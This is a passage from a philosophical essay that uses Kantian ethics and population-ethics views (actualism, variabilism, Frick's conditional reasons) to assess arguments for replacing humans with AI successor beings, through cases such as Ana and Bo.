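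Kant contrasts price with dignity (4:434). Something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while something with dignity has no equivalent. A lathe has a price, so a firm that replaces an old one with a better one has nothing to regret. Kant says that skill and hard work have a market price, and that wit and a lively imagination have an "affective price" because we enjoy them. Dignity belongs only to morality, and to humanity "insofar as it is capable of morality" (4:435).

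Advocates of replacement mostly praise the successors for qualities that, in Kant's terms, have a price rather than dignity. An AI being that proved theorems a thousand times faster than any human and told better jokes would have very valuable skills, but it would not be an equivalent for a slow, humourless man who was capable of morality. A successor that behaved better than we do would be a harder case if dignity depended on behaviour, but Kant's phrase about being capable of morality suggests that the capacity is enough, and wicked people would otherwise have no dignity.

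### An end that nobody has to produce

An end is usually something we try to bring about, such as a meal or a cure. Kant says rational beings are ends in a different sense. He holds that we must think of a person "not as an end to be effected" but as something "never to be acted against" (4:437).

Suppose someone kills 8 billion humans and creates 80 billion AI beings with the same capacity for morality. If rational beings were ends to produce, this would be a gain of 72 billion. If they are ends that we must never act against, the killer has acted against 8 billion of them, and creating the 80 billion does nothing to make up for it. Similarly, someone who breaks a promise to you can't make up for it by making and keeping ten promises to strangers, and respect for promises gives nobody a reason to make as many as possible.

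So the Formula of Humanity gives us no reason to create successors, however many there would be or however well they would live. But Kant's remark gives us no reason to keep the species going either, since people who freely stop having children don't act against anyone. Frick's view that humanity's value calls on us to sustain it goes further. Kant does say that we should further other people's ends as much as we can (4:430), but this duty doesn't require us to create more people who have ends.

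David Cummiskey objects in *Kantian Consequentialism* (1996) that dignity only stops us from trading persons for things that have a price. When there are persons on both sides, he argues, their equal dignity may favour the larger number, so it can be right to sacrifice one person to save two. Many philosophers who reject his general argument would accept something like it in an emergency. Kerstein discusses a case in which we can save a million people from a nuclear conflagration only by using one person who has no chance to refuse, and Kant's ban on using people seems too strict there. But in that case a million people will die if we don't act, whereas nobody will die if a company leaves 80 billion successors unbuilt. To extend Cummiskey's argument from rescue to replacement, we have to assume that rational beings are ends to produce, which Kant denies.

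In the *Groundwork*, Kant says we should help bring about a "realm of ends", a community of rational beings who all live by laws that each of them could lay down. An advocate of replacement might argue that AI beings designed to act well might come closer to this ideal than humans ever have. But we can work towards Kant's ideal only by following its laws ourselves, and they forbid treating any member merely as a means. He adds that these laws bind us fully even when we can't count on anyone else to follow them (4:438–439). A regime that killed unreliable humans to make room for dependable machines would therefore be breaking the laws it wanted everyone to obey.

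### When using someone becomes merely using them

Most modern accounts of "merely as a means" start from Kant's example of a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, with no intention of doing so. Kant says that the lender can't possibly agree to being treated this way, and so can't share the end of the action (4:429–430). Philosophers disagree about what "can't" means here.

Onora O'Neill takes it to mean that the lender has no chance to refuse, because he doesn't know what the borrower is really doing. A mugger's victim does know what is happening, but refusing won't stop the mugger. On O'Neill's account, we use someone merely as a means if they couldn't prevent it by refusing. This seems to condemn too much. An unconscious jogger can't refuse resuscitation, and if I lie to my sister-in-law to keep my wife's birthday party a surprise, I give her no chance to refuse her part in the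 plan.

Christine Korsgaard argues that the lender can't share the borrower's end because the borrower's behaviour prevents him from choosing whether to contribute to it. Kerstein tests this with a case in which lost hikers secretly follow a more experienced man down a mountain because they are too embarrassed to ask for help. They prevent him from choosing whether to help them, but it is hard to believe that they wrong him.

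Kerstein has proposed a stricter test of whether someone can share an end. You can't share my end if pursuing it would defeat an end of yours that you would refuse to give up even if you knew everything mine would achieve. A patient who wants to attend his daughter's wedding can't share a surgeon's end of taking his heart and lungs, even if the organs would save several lives. The test applies to the surgeon's proximate end, what he wants to get directly from using the patient, because almost anyone could share his remoter end of saving lives. But the test also has the awkward result that two tennis players who both want to win a tournament can't share each other's ends, though neither wrongs the other by trying to win. In *How to Treat Persons* (2013), Kerstein combined the question about ends with one about consent, which helps with this case because both players agreed to play.

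Ronald Green suggests that we use people merely as means when we use them in ways they "could not also impartially accept". Kerstein (2023), in *Notes to Treating Persons as Means*, observes that some might think a healthy person could impartially accept dying so that five others can live. An advocate of replacement could go further and say that we could all impartially accept giving way to happier and more numerous beings. If that were right, Green's test would not protect people when others' combined interests outweighed theirs.

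Parfit thought accounts like O'Neill's and Korsgaard's overlook the word "merely". On his rough definition in *On What Matters*, we treat someone merely as a means if we use them and regard them as a tool whose well-being and moral claims we ignore. A gangster might regard a barista this way, but he does nothing wrong when he pays her for a coffee. If moral concern for someone limits what we would do to them, we aren't treating them merely as a means, even if we harm them terribly. Suppose a regime forced people to build its successors but, out of real concern, fed them well and kept their families together. On Parfit's account, it would not be treating them merely as means. He could still condemn the regime, because he thought harming people as a means can be wrong whatever our attitude to them.

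In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon doubts that the idea of mere use explains much about which acts are wrong. He thinks an agent's reasons usually affect what an act means, and how much blame the agent deserves, more than whether the act is permissible. Suppose two officials sign identical orders to evict a village for a data centre, one because he despises obsolete humans and the other with regret. The villagers have more reason to resent the first, but if the eviction is wrong, it is equally wrong in both cases, because the villagers lose the same homes for the same data centre. On this view, someone who says "you are using me" still has to explain what is objectionable about what the other person is doing to her.

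### People who contribute without agreeing to it

Three hypothetical people help to build AI successors. Ana rates a model's answers for a company. The company tells her she is improving a customer-service program, but its managers intend the model as a step towards beings who will replace humans. Ben has written on internet forums for years, and the company copies his posts into its training data without asking him. Chloe voted against a government programme to create successors, but part of her taxes funds it. The table shows whether each account implies that somebody is using Ana, Ben or Chloe merely as a means.

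| Account | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O'Neill: they can't avert the use by dissenting | Yes | Yes, if copying his posts counts as using him | Yes, as with any tax |
| Korsgaard: the agent prevents them from choosing whether to contribute to the end | Yes | Yes, with the same condition | Yes |
| Kerstein: they can't share the proximate end | Probably not | Probably not | Depends on which end is proximate |
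| Parfit: the agent sees them as a mere tool | Depends on the managers | Depends on the managers | Probably not |

Ana has the clearest complaint, because the company hid what the work was for and she might have refused it had she known. Surprisingly, Kerstein's test of ends misses her case. The company's proximate end is to get accurate ratings, and she shares it. She would reject the remote end. Kerstein has good reason to look at proximate ends in the transplant case, where the noble aim is the remote one, but in Ana's case the harmless aim is the proximate one. A defender of the test could redescribe the proximate end as "getting ratings for a successor to humanity", but the result would then depend on how we describe what the company is doing. It seems better to say that the company wrongs her by deceiving her about something so important, whichever end we call proximate.

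It is less clear that the company uses Ben at all. Kerstein lists as an open question whether using people's cells or data amounts to using them. On his view, we use a person through using their capacities, and the review of *How to Treat Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews praises the way he applies this to researchers who use donated specimens for purposes the donors didn't intend. Ben's posts are products of his knowledge and wit, so his case seems similar. But if Ben wrote 100,000 words out of 10 trillion in the training data, he supplied one word in every 100 million. We often make small uses of people without asking them, such as standing in someone's shadow to avoid the sun. The size of Ben's contribution doesn't decide whether the company uses him, but it does make it hard to believe that taking the posts wrongs him seriously, unless they contain something private or he had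 asked the company not to take them.

Chloe can't object only that she had no choice, because that is also true of the taxes that pay for hospitals. In section 29 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls gives a political reading of Kant's idea. He says that a society treats its members as ends if it forgoes gains that don't contribute to everyone's prospects, and as means if it lowers some people's prospects so that others can have more. A hospital tax can improve Chloe's prospects even if she never gets ill. A tax for successors who will take over the resources she lives on makes her pay for her own loss. Her objection is weaker if the successors come only after she has died and her own life goes on as before, though she might still object to the effect on her children's prospects.

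### People in the way

Suppose a government wants a valley for solar panels to power its AI successors, and it drives out or kills the people who live there. The government isn't using these people, because it wants nothing from them except their absence and would have preferred to find the valley empty.

Warren Quinn drew this distinction in *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (1989). He calls harming people in order to benefit from their presence opportunistic agency, and harming them in order to remove an obstacle eliminative agency. A government that enslaved the villagers to assemble the panels would be acting opportunistically, and its plan would fail if they escaped. A government that only wanted the land would be satisfied if they left. Kerstein gives a gentler example, in which an usher at a concert pushes a spectator aside to reach a child who is about to fall from a balcony.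 She does something to the spectator to achieve her end, but she doesn't use him, because she doesn't want him to play any part in the rescue.

In its simplest form, replacement by killing is therefore eliminative. The killers remove the victims to make room for the successors but do not use them as means, just as a builder who clears trees for a road does not use the trees to build it. Kant overgeneralized when he said that people who attack the freedom or property of others intend to use them merely as means (4:430). This is true of a slave trader but not of someone who attacks the inhabitants of a valley only to empty it.

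This doesn't help the advocate of replacement much, because the ban on mere use is only part of the Formula of Humanity. Someone who kills villagers for their land doesn't use them merely as a means, but he plainly acts against them as ends. He treats their lives as worth less than a site for solar panels, which in Kant's terms gives them a price.

Quinn suggested that harmful elimination may be somewhat easier to justify than harmful exploitation. But the most persuasive examples of justified elimination involve people who pose a threat, such as an attacker we push away in self-defence. The villagers threaten no one and merely live on land that somebody else could use more efficiently. If that made killing them easier to justify, the poor would always be in danger from the rich.

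Quinn distinguishes harm that an agent foresees but doesn't intend from harm that comes from using people or from removing them as obstacles. Suppose that AI companies outbid households for electricity until the households can't heat their homes. The companies don't need the households for anything, and don't need them gone. A great deal of displacement might happen through ordinary purchases that each buyer could defend. Kant's duty to further other people's ends applies here, though it is less strict than the ban on mere use and allows some latitude over when and how much to help. A company that knows people will freeze has little of that latitude, since people need a heated home to pursue almost any other end.

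### People who work for successors willingly

Many AI researchers know what they are building, and some of them hope that it will succeed humanity. If an engineer spends thirty years on this work, understands its purpose, shares both its immediate and its ultimate goals, and could resign at any time, then on most of these accounts his employer uses him but not merely as a means. Parfit's account may be an exception, because it depends on how the employer regards him.

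Consent doesn't settle every case of this kind. In an example that Kerstein discusses, a rich man offers to pay for a poor woman's children to attend excellent schools if she becomes his personal slave. She understands the offer, and he doesn't threaten to make her worse off than she would be without him. Many people still think he would be just using her. A company could similarly offer the only decent wages in a poor region for work that will eventually destroy the region's livelihood. We might call this exploitation because the company takes unfair advantage of the workers' poverty, but that complaint would be just as strong if the work had nothing to do with creating AI successors.

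Kant also thought that people could treat themselves merely as means, as when a man kills himself to escape a burdensome life (4:429). He would presumably have said the same of someone who volunteered to die so that an AI being could have his share of energy. Kerstein finds it hard to see how, on Kant's view, people treat themselves merely as means when they violate duties to themselves, and many people who value consent would think that the choice was the volunteer's to make. However, Kant sets aside the question of when someone may risk their life, and nothing he says here counts against devoting a career to beings one will never meet.

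A willing worker agrees only to his own part. His enthusiasm doesn't supply Ana's consent, or the villagers'.

### Generations that toil for later ones

Long before AI successors were a concern, philosophers worried that history uses people for the sake of later generations. In the third thesis of *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), Kant argued that nature intends humans to use their own reason to produce everything beyond their animal existence. Nobody lives long enough to develop reason fully, so each generation has to pass the work on to the next. Kant found it strange that earlier generations seem to labour only for the sake of later ones, and that only the last will live in the building that all the others worked on.

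He published this a year before the Formula of Humanity, and the two may look inconsistent. The word "unintentionally", which he puts in brackets, partly reconciles them. Earlier generations didn't set out to serve later ones, and no person made them do it. As the philosopher Pauline Kleingeld explains in *Kant, History, and the Idea of Moral Development*, Kant thought progress comes through self-interest and conflict, which drive people to form states and eventually drive states to seek peace. A farmer who drained a marsh in 1400 to feed his family also helped his descendants, but nobody used him to benefit them.

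This changes if someone adopts nature's supposed plan as their own and makes other people serve it. Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable describes a process that, like Kant's history, can reach its outcome without anyone intending it. But if a company deceives Ana on the grounds that succession is coming anyway, the company is using her. The direction of history doesn't remove its responsibility, just as it wouldn't excuse a landlord who forced the farmer to drain the marsh.

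Kant accepted that earlier generations work for the benefit of later ones because he thought the species would live on and fulfil its destiny, though each individual dies. In a footnote, he wonders whether individuals on other planets might each achieve their destiny in a single life, whereas among humans "only the race" can hope to do so. A long-lived AI being might resemble those aliens, since it could enjoy what it had built. But if such beings replaced humans, we would lose Kant's consolation, because every human generation would have worked towards a final outcome that no human would enjoy.

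Alexander Herzen, a Russian socialist who watched the revolutions of 1848 fail, gave this worry a famous image. A speaker in his *From the Other Shore* asks whether people alive today should be reduced to "caryatids supporting a floor for others some day to dance on". A caryatid is a statue of a woman that serves as a column. Isaiah Berlin, writing in The New York Review of Books, read Herzen as attacking everyone who justifies killing thousands now by promising happiness to millions later. On this reading, Herzen thought that such promises were a delusion, because the killing is certain and the happiness may never come, and that people need closer ends, such as "the laborer's daily wage, or pleasure in the work performed".

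*The Invisible Future* (2025), on the blog Six Foot Turkey, disputes this reading. It points out that the line belongs to a character in a dialogue, who elsewhere predicts a revolution in which the innocent and the guilty will perish together. The character does say that every phase of history is an aim in itself and not a means. But he concludes that we should let each phase go without expecting it to gain anything from the next, just as the Roman patricians gained little from Christianity.

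Whatever Herzen himself believed, his character shows that we can refuse to see a generation as a means and still accept its destruction. An advocate of replacement could likewise argue that human civilisation was worth having for its own sake, and that ending it now would take nothing away from that. Kant would answer that persons, rather than civilisations, are ends in themselves, and that this status limits what we may do to them for as long as they live. A civilisation's splendid past therefore gives no one permission to kill its members.

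According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, Rawls gave the first systematic account of obligations to future people within a theory of justice. In section 44 of *A Theory of Justice*, he discusses Herzen's remark that human development is "a kind of chronological unfairness", since later people profit from their predecessors' work without bearing the same burdens, and Kant's similar puzzlement. Rawls thought these feelings were natural but misplaced. We can do things for our descendants and they can do nothing for us, and because nobody can change this, it is neither just nor unjust. But a society can be unjust in how much it asks one generation to give up for another.

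His answer is a principle of just savings. Each generation should save what it could reasonably want earlier generations to have saved for it. The purpose of saving is to establish and preserve just institutions, and once these are secure, no generation has to make later ones richer still. Rawls contrasted this with utilitarianism, which might demand heavy sacrifices from poor generations to benefit much richer ones. Suppose a generation at level 60 could live at 30 and thereby raise each of the next ten generations, all the same size as it, from 90 to 100. For each person who loses 30 units, later people gain 100 in total. A utilitarian would recommend the sacrifice. Rawls would not, because the people making it are already worse off than those who would gain.

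A programme that lowered living standards now to create AI beings at level 100 would require the same kind of sacrifice. Chloe could use Rawls's principle to object to it even if she had no objection to the successors themselves. But the principle limits what one generation must do for the next. Rawls assumes that there will be later people and asks what we should leave them, so his principle doesn't determine who they should be. Nor does he forbid a generation from choosing to save more, so nobody would have Chloe's complaint if everyone who made the sacrifice were as willing as the engineer.

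### Whether "humanity" includes AI persons

Kant's formula of humanity applies to rational beings in general, not only to our species. He insists that duty must hold for all rational beings and that we can't derive it from the peculiarities of human nature (4:425), and he introduces the formula with the claim that "rational nature exists as end in itself" (4:429). Allen Wood, whose translation is quoted here, explains in a note that "humanity" means our rational capacity to set ends, find means to them and organise them into a whole. Kant distinguishes it from "animality", which covers our instincts for survival, procreation and company. A being could therefore have humanity in his sense without being human, as he seems to have thought the inhabitants of other planets might.

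If an AI being had the same rational capacities as a person, the formula would protect it too, but it is not obvious which capacities it would need. An AI system might set goals and plan very well without any understanding of obligation. It would then have humanity in the sense of Wood's note. But Kant reserves dignity for humanity that is capable of morality, and in other works he treats the capacity to be accountable to moral laws as a further capacity, which he calls "personality". The formula would therefore probably not protect an AI system that could plan but could not recognise a duty.

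Some Kantians think that no machine could have practical reason. In the 2022 collection *Kant and Artificial Intelligence*, Dieter Schönecker argues that practical reason, for Kant, depends on moral feelings that computers don't have. Kant's later *Metaphysics of Morals* supports this, saying that a human being without any moral feeling would be morally dead. But the *Groundwork* gives feeling a smaller role, saying that duty doesn't rest on feelings at all, but on the relation of rational beings to one another (4:434). Schönecker's argument also wouldn't exclude a machine that did have moral feelings. Whether any machine will is a question about consciousness, which Kant's ethics can't answer.

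Another doubt is whether an AI can be autonomous if a developer chooses the ends it is trained to pursue. Kant contrasts a will that gives itself the law with one that obeys an "alien impulse" (4:444). But humans don't choose their first desires either. Those come from evolution and our parents, and Kant thinks we are autonomous because we can ask whether to act on them. If an AI being could ask whether to act on the ends it was trained to pursue, and sometimes decide not to, its origin would be a poor reason to treat it as a thing.

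The formula's scope is also unsettled for humans, and Kerstein notes that Kant's readers disagree about whether it covers embryos and people in a persistent vegetative state. Someone could hold that it covers every member of our species, whatever their capacities, because our species is a rational kind. This view would protect infants without excluding rational beings of other kinds.

An AI person who already exists would therefore have the same protection as Ana or the villagers. Its makers could not trick it as the company tricked Ana, by telling it that its work served one purpose when it served another that it would reject. Moravec's plan to keep robots in a bondage they enjoy would need a much better defence than their enjoyment, particularly if their designers had removed their ability to refuse. And people who wanted to preserve humanity could not delete AI persons to free electricity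 for human homes, however many humans it would support. Kant gives no priority to our species here, so if AI persons and humans shared a power grid, neither group could destroy the other, and they would need a further principle for dividing the power.

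## Whether a being's standing can depend on our choice to create it

Successors would exist to defend our choice to create them, but no successor would exist to complain if we chose not to. So the people who plan replacement seem to decide whose interests count when we judge their plan. A case with only two beings shows where contractualists and their critics start to disagree over whether morality can work like this.

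### Ana and Bo

This illustrative case uses invented numbers. Under Keep, Ana lives 40 more good years, and Bo, an AI being that a company could build, never exists. Under Replace, the company kills Ana and uses the resources she would have lived on to run Bo, who lives 400 good years. A good year is worth as much to Bo as to Ana, and the choice affects nobody else.

There are at least five views about whose interests count:

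- Presentism: only people who exist now count.
- Necessitarianism: only people who exist whichever option we choose count.
- Actualism: only people who exist at some time, given what we in fact choose, count.
- Variabilism: everyone counts, but a loss counts against an option only if the person who suffers it exists at some time under that option.
- Inclusivism: all possible beings count, whether or not anyone creates them.

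Frick's doctoral thesis, *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014), criticises presentism, necessitarianism and actualism. Variabilism comes from Roberts's *Abortion and the Moral Significance of Merely Possible Persons* (2010). It is the view about losses that she applied to human extinction in her later draft, under another name. "Inclusivism" is only a convenient label.

What each view implies may depend on whether existing can benefit Bo. If it can, Bo gains 400 years from Replace and loses 400 from Keep. If it can't, he loses nothing from Keep.

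| View | If existing can benefit Bo | If existing can't benefit Bo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presentism | Keep | Keep |
| Necessitarianism | Keep | Keep |
| Actualism | Whichever the company chooses | Keep |
| Variabilism | Keep | Keep |
| Inclusivism | Replace | Keep |

In the right-hand column, every view favours Keep, because Ana is the only one with anything to lose. So the dispute about who counts affects the verdict in Ana's case only if a good life can benefit the being who gets it, as Parfit thought it could.

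Suppose a being's standing can depend on our choice to create it. Presentists and necessitarians still ignore Bo, and variabilists ignore his loss of 400 years because he loses them only in the outcome where he never exists. Inclusivists compare 400 years with 40 and choose Replace.

Actualists approve of whatever the company does. If it chooses Keep, Bo never exists, so only Ana counts, and Replace would have deprived her of 40 years. If it chooses Replace, Bo exists and his 400 years outweigh her 40, so the company ought to have killed her. Ana's objection therefore succeeds only if the company chooses Keep.

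Contractualists can avoid this by asking, as Finneron-Burns does, who could complain about each principle if everyone followed it. Ana can complain about a principle that permits Replace because she would lose 40 years. Nobody can complain about a principle that forbids it, because then Ana lives and Bo never exists. So Ana can reasonably reject the permissive principle, whatever the company actually does. This is close to Roberts's variabilism, but it concerns complaints against principles rather than losses in outcomes.

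Bo would presumably be grateful for Replace and speak up for it. Pummer considers the objection that views like this one rely on an asymmetry between complaints and gratitude. But Bo's gratitude doesn't remove Ana's objection, any more than the football fans' enjoyment removes Jones's.

### Giving Bo's claim a smaller weight

We could give existential claims a weight *w* between 0 and 1, instead of ignoring them or counting them fully. Bo's claim to 400 years would then count as 400*w*, against 40 for Ana's. Replace, which involves killing Ana, wins if *w* is above 0.1. An advocate of replacement therefore doesn't have to give a year of Bo's life anywhere near as much weight as a year of Ana's.

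Even a small weight might not protect Ana. If the company could run Bo for 4,000 years, the threshold would fall to 0.01. If it could run a thousand Bos for 400 years each, and we added up their claims, the threshold would be 0.0001. A contractualist who compares individuals one at a time wouldn't add up those claims, but a single Bo with a very long life would still be a problem.

*Saving Lives vs Creating Lives* (Chappell 2022) reaches a similar result with a different argument. Chappell thinks we have weak impersonal reasons to create lives, and both impersonal and personal reasons to help people who already exist. This explains why paying people to have babies is no substitute for buying bednets that prevent malaria. But he accepts that enough weak reasons to create people can add up to an overwhelmingly strong one. Scanlon's test would not allow this, because impersonal reasons are not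 grounds for rejecting a principle.

Roberts doubts that any positive weight is right. If failing to create twenty happy children were as bad as letting one existing child fall from level 10 to level 0, *w* would be 0.05. She asks defenders of such weights to say what the ratio is, and denies that she could make up for mistreating her own child by having twenty more. Most of us would agree, though this may be partly because parents have special duties to their children. In a footnote, she considers a bobcat kitten that she holds in her hands, to which she has no parental duty. She thinks creating twenty happy kittens still wouldn't make it permissible to leave that one to suffer.

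Jeff McMahan, whose explanation of why extinction is bad she is criticising, admits that he faces a dilemma. If our reason to create well-off people is weak, then our reason to avoid extinction is also weaker than many people believe. If it is strong, people will have a duty to have children far more often than most of us would accept. There may be no value of *w* high enough to explain why extinction is terrible but low enough to leave couples free not to have children and Ana alive.

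### A Bo whose life would be bad

All five views would reject Replace if it gave Bo 400 years of misery, because Ana would die and nobody would gain. To tell the views apart, we need a case in which an existing person benefits. Suppose that under Refrain, Ana lives 40 more years and Bo never exists. Under Exploit, the company forces Bo to do research that gives Ana 10 extra years. Bo lives for 400 years, each as bad for him as a year of Ana's life is good for her.

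| View | If a bad life is worse for Bo than never existing | If it is not worse for him |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presentism | Exploit | Exploit |
| Necessitarianism | Exploit | Exploit |
| Actualism | Whichever the company doesn't choose | Exploit |
| Variabilism | Refrain | Exploit |
| Inclusivism | Refrain | Exploit |

The result in the right-hand column protected Ana in the first case, but here it is appalling. People who deny that existence can benefit anyone need some way to condemn Exploit. They could say that Bo's suffering is bad in itself, as Parfit said of Sam's.

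Another option is asymmetric comparativism, the view that a miserable life can be worse for someone than never existing even though a happy life is not better. Nebel tries to explain this asymmetry in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*. He starts from a similar asymmetry about early death and uses the idea of conditional goods, which are good only if some condition holds. If he is right, we should read the right-hand column of the first table and the left-hand column of the second. An inclusivist can then count every possible being and still choose both Keep and Refrain. So if we deny that never existing makes Bo worse off, we may be able to protect Ana without denying him standing.

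Actualists face Hare's problem again, because their view implies that whatever the company does, it should have done the opposite. If it doesn't create Bo, only Ana counts, and she has missed out on 10 years. If it creates and exploits him, his suffering counts for more than her gain.

### Objections to excluding Bo

Roberts introduced variabilism because of cases like Exploit. If merely possible people don't matter at all, she argues, it seems permissible, and even obligatory, to give them miserable lives whenever this benefits existing or future people. Presentists and necessitarians have no good reply. Presentists also have to ignore a person who will certainly live in 2150, whereas Scanlon counts that person.

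Some presentists deliberately tie standing to the power to create. Frick quotes David Heyd, who gives moral standing only to those who decide whether to create others, although he admits that the people they create are the same kind of being and will have the same status once they exist. On this view, a human company deciding whether to build Bo would have to consider only the humans affected. But the view gives no guidance on how to decide when our decision will itself change Bo's status.

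Necessitarians count a person who will live in 2150 only if she will exist whatever we do. But large policies change who is born, so perhaps hardly anyone that far in the future meets this condition. Frick also considers a version that counts everyone's suffering but only necessary people's happiness. It gives the right verdicts on Keep and Refrain, though it can seem designed to do so. It can't explain why the hasty developer should have waited, because each system's existence depends on the developer's choice and neither system suffers.

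He repeats Hare's objection to actualism, that whether an act is right or wrong shouldn't depend on whether we perform it. He adds a case in which we must create either J, who will live in agony for 25 years, or K, who will live in agony for 50. Creating J seems less bad. Yet actualists have to say that if we create J, we should have created K instead, because K doesn't exist and so K's suffering doesn't count.

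In *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, Spencer defends part of actualism. He thinks that some options are permissible if we choose them but not if we choose something else, and that no option is permissible only if we don't choose it. On his "stable actualism", we can never be permitted to create a miserable person merely because we aren't going to. But we may decline to create a happy person, Joy, even though, if we do create her, it will be true that we ought to have created her.

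This helps with Exploit but doesn't help Ana. In a footnote, Spencer considers a case that Roberts uses against actualism. One option gives A a life at level 100, and B never exists. The other gives A a life at 0 and B a life at 100. Spencer thinks actualists get this case right, and that if we choose the second option, both options are permissible. If Ana's loss were the only thing against Replace, it's hard to see how he could condemn it, because Bo gains ten times as much as she loses. But he sets rights aside, and he could still appeal to them to forbid killing her.

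Spencer supports his view by appealing to how we would look back on each choice. If we create Joy, we will be glad that we did, and if we don't, we will have nothing to regret. This evidence is less reliable when an option kills people. After a complete replacement, Ana would be dead and unable to disagree. Only successors would be left to look back, and they would probably be glad of the replacement.

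### Gustafsson's sequential cases

The objections so far have mostly been that it is strange for rightness to depend on choice. Gustafsson (2024), in *The Need for Merely Possible People*, argues that excluding people who never exist can also harm the people we do count. He considers sequences of choices. In his first case, we decide whether to create Bob and, if we do, we then decide whether to favour him or Alice.

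| What we do | Alice's well-being | Bob's well-being |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Don't create Bob | 3 | Never exists |
| Create Bob, then favour Bob | 2 | 5 |
| Create Bob, then favour Alice | 4 | 1 |

Suppose that we won't create Bob, but that we would favour him if we did. An actualist who wants the largest total first considers what we would do if Bob existed. Bob would then count, and favouring him would give a total of 7 instead of 5, so creating him would leave Alice with 2. Since Bob won't in fact exist, only Alice counts now, and she gets 3 if we don't create him. The actualist therefore concludes that we should not create Bob. But Alice could have had 4 if we had created Bob and then favoured her, so following the theory leaves the only person who counts, by the actualist's own standard, worse off than she could have been.

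Gustafsson argues that the actualist can't appeal to Bob's interests, even if Bob would have counted had we done this, because Bob doesn't in fact exist. I think this is right, and it leaves the actualist without the obvious objection to giving Alice 4, which is that Bob would be left with 1 when he could have had 5.

In the second case, we can stop immediately, which leaves Alice alone with 2, or go on to a second choice. There we can create Bob, with 1 for Alice and 7 for him, or leave Alice alone with 3. Suppose again that we will in fact stop, but would create Bob if we went on. At the second choice, an actualist would favour creating him, because he would then be actual and the total would be 8 instead of 3. Foreseeing this, the actualist stops at the start. Alice gets 2 when she could have had 3, and Bob exists in neither outcome.

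An actualist might try to avoid this by planning around what we could do rather than what we would do. In the first case, we would plan to create Bob and then favour Alice. But once Bob exists, he counts, so under the theory we should favour him. Alice ends up with 2, which is even worse for her than if we had not created him. The reply works for the second case, so Gustafsson constructs a third, in which versions of utilitarianism that use either the total or the average would leave Alice alone at −1 when she could have been alone at 1. Every way of going through that case violates the theory at some point.

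Variabilists seem to avoid these problems. At the second choice in the second case, they would not create Bob, because Alice's loss of 2 counts and Bob's loss of 7 doesn't. Alice then gets 3. In the first case, they would also decline to create Bob, like the actualist, but they wouldn't have to say that giving Alice 4 was better for everyone who counts, because Bob exists in that outcome and his loss of 4 counts.

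### Objections to variabilism

Variabilists also can't explain why the hasty developer should have waited. The system at level 40 has lost nothing, and the other system's loss occurs only in the outcome where that system never exists.

McMahan raises another objection with an example about populating a distant planet, which we can apply to AI. Suppose a company could create a million AI beings and knows from statistics that 990,000 would have lives at level 10 and 10,000 would have lives at −10. If the suffering counts against creating them and the happiness doesn't count in favour, the company apparently mustn't create them, however small the unlucky minority is. This seems too strict, and a similar argument would forbid human reproduction.

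Roberts answers that we should judge the choice from the perspective of each possible person, using what we know before we choose. Each of the million would have a 99% chance of a good life, which gives an expected level of 9.8. She compares this to giving your own child a treatment that will very probably help greatly but has a small chance of going badly wrong. You may be permitted to try it, even if it then goes wrong. Creating the million could be permissible for the same reason, although she still thinks the world in which some of them suffer is worse than the one in which none exist.

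Her reply suits contractualists because it doesn't let the happy majority compensate for the miserable minority. But it works only if the company can't tell in advance which training runs would produce the miserable systems. If it could, those systems would no longer have a 99% chance of a happy life, and the company would have to leave them out, as it would have to leave out the miserable Bo.

### Frick's conditional reasons

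Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, thinks these views share a mistake. They disagree about whose well-being matters, but they agree that when someone's well-being matters, we have a reason to bring it about. He calls this the teleological picture, and thinks instead that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence.

He compares creating people to making promises. I have a reason to make sure that, if I make a promise, I keep it. I can satisfy this by making a promise and keeping it, or by making no promise. So the fact that I would keep a promise gives me no reason to make it. But if I know that I would break any promise I made, I can satisfy it only by not making one. Similarly, we have a reason to make sure that, if we create someone, their life is worth living. If Bo's life would be good, we can satisfy this either by creating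 him or by not creating him, but if it would be bad, we can satisfy it only by not creating him.

For Ana and Bo, the result is Keep. Ana exists, so her 40 years give the company a reason to let her live. Bo's 400 years would give it a reason to treat him well if he existed, but no reason to bring him into existence. Unlike the actualist's verdict, this one stays the same if the company kills Ana and builds Bo. The company may then have to keep Bo running for the sake of his happiness, but that doesn't mean it should have built him.

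Frick also wants to explain why the hasty developer should have waited. In his thesis he adds a selection requirement, roughly that if we are going to create one being or another, we have reason to choose the one who would be better off. Suppose a society will create a next generation in any case, and could create either human children at level 60 or AI beings at level 100. If the requirement applies across different kinds of beings, it seems to favour the AI beings over the human children. Frick could reply that would-be parents have interests of their own, or appeal to his view that humanity is valuable for its own sake. But on this point his theory protects Ana much better than it protects her future grandchildren.

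Critics have challenged the comparison with promises, among other things. Aaron (2022) argues that the proposed analogies fail, and that helping people for their own sakes doesn't imply that we have no reason to create happy ones. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Frick of equivocating because he first uses "state-regarding reasons" to mean reasons to bring valuable things into existence, but later seems to use the term to draw a very different distinction. Someone could then accept that people matter for their own sakes and still think that good lives are worth creating. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find his account more plausible than earlier ones but still criticise it.

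The asymmetry may not need such a deep explanation. In *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, Chappell suggests that it only reflects the fact that creating a happy child usually demands a lot of us, while not creating a miserable one demands little. If so, the asymmetry should weaken when creating a happy being demands little of a company. Spencer imagines such a case, in which we could create Joy by pressing a button and would never interact with her. He still thinks we may decline. I share his intuition, but I'm less confident of it than I am that the company shouldn't kill Ana. Even if creating the new beings were easy, Replace would still demand her life, so Chappell could accept that we often have reason to create happy AI beings without accepting that anyone has to die for them.

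### Building Bo first and choosing later

Ana has a strong case on most of these views as long as Bo doesn't exist. The company could try to get around this in two steps. First it builds Bo and runs him on spare power, while Ana lives as before. Then the power runs short, leaving enough for Ana's 40 years or Bo's 400, but not both.

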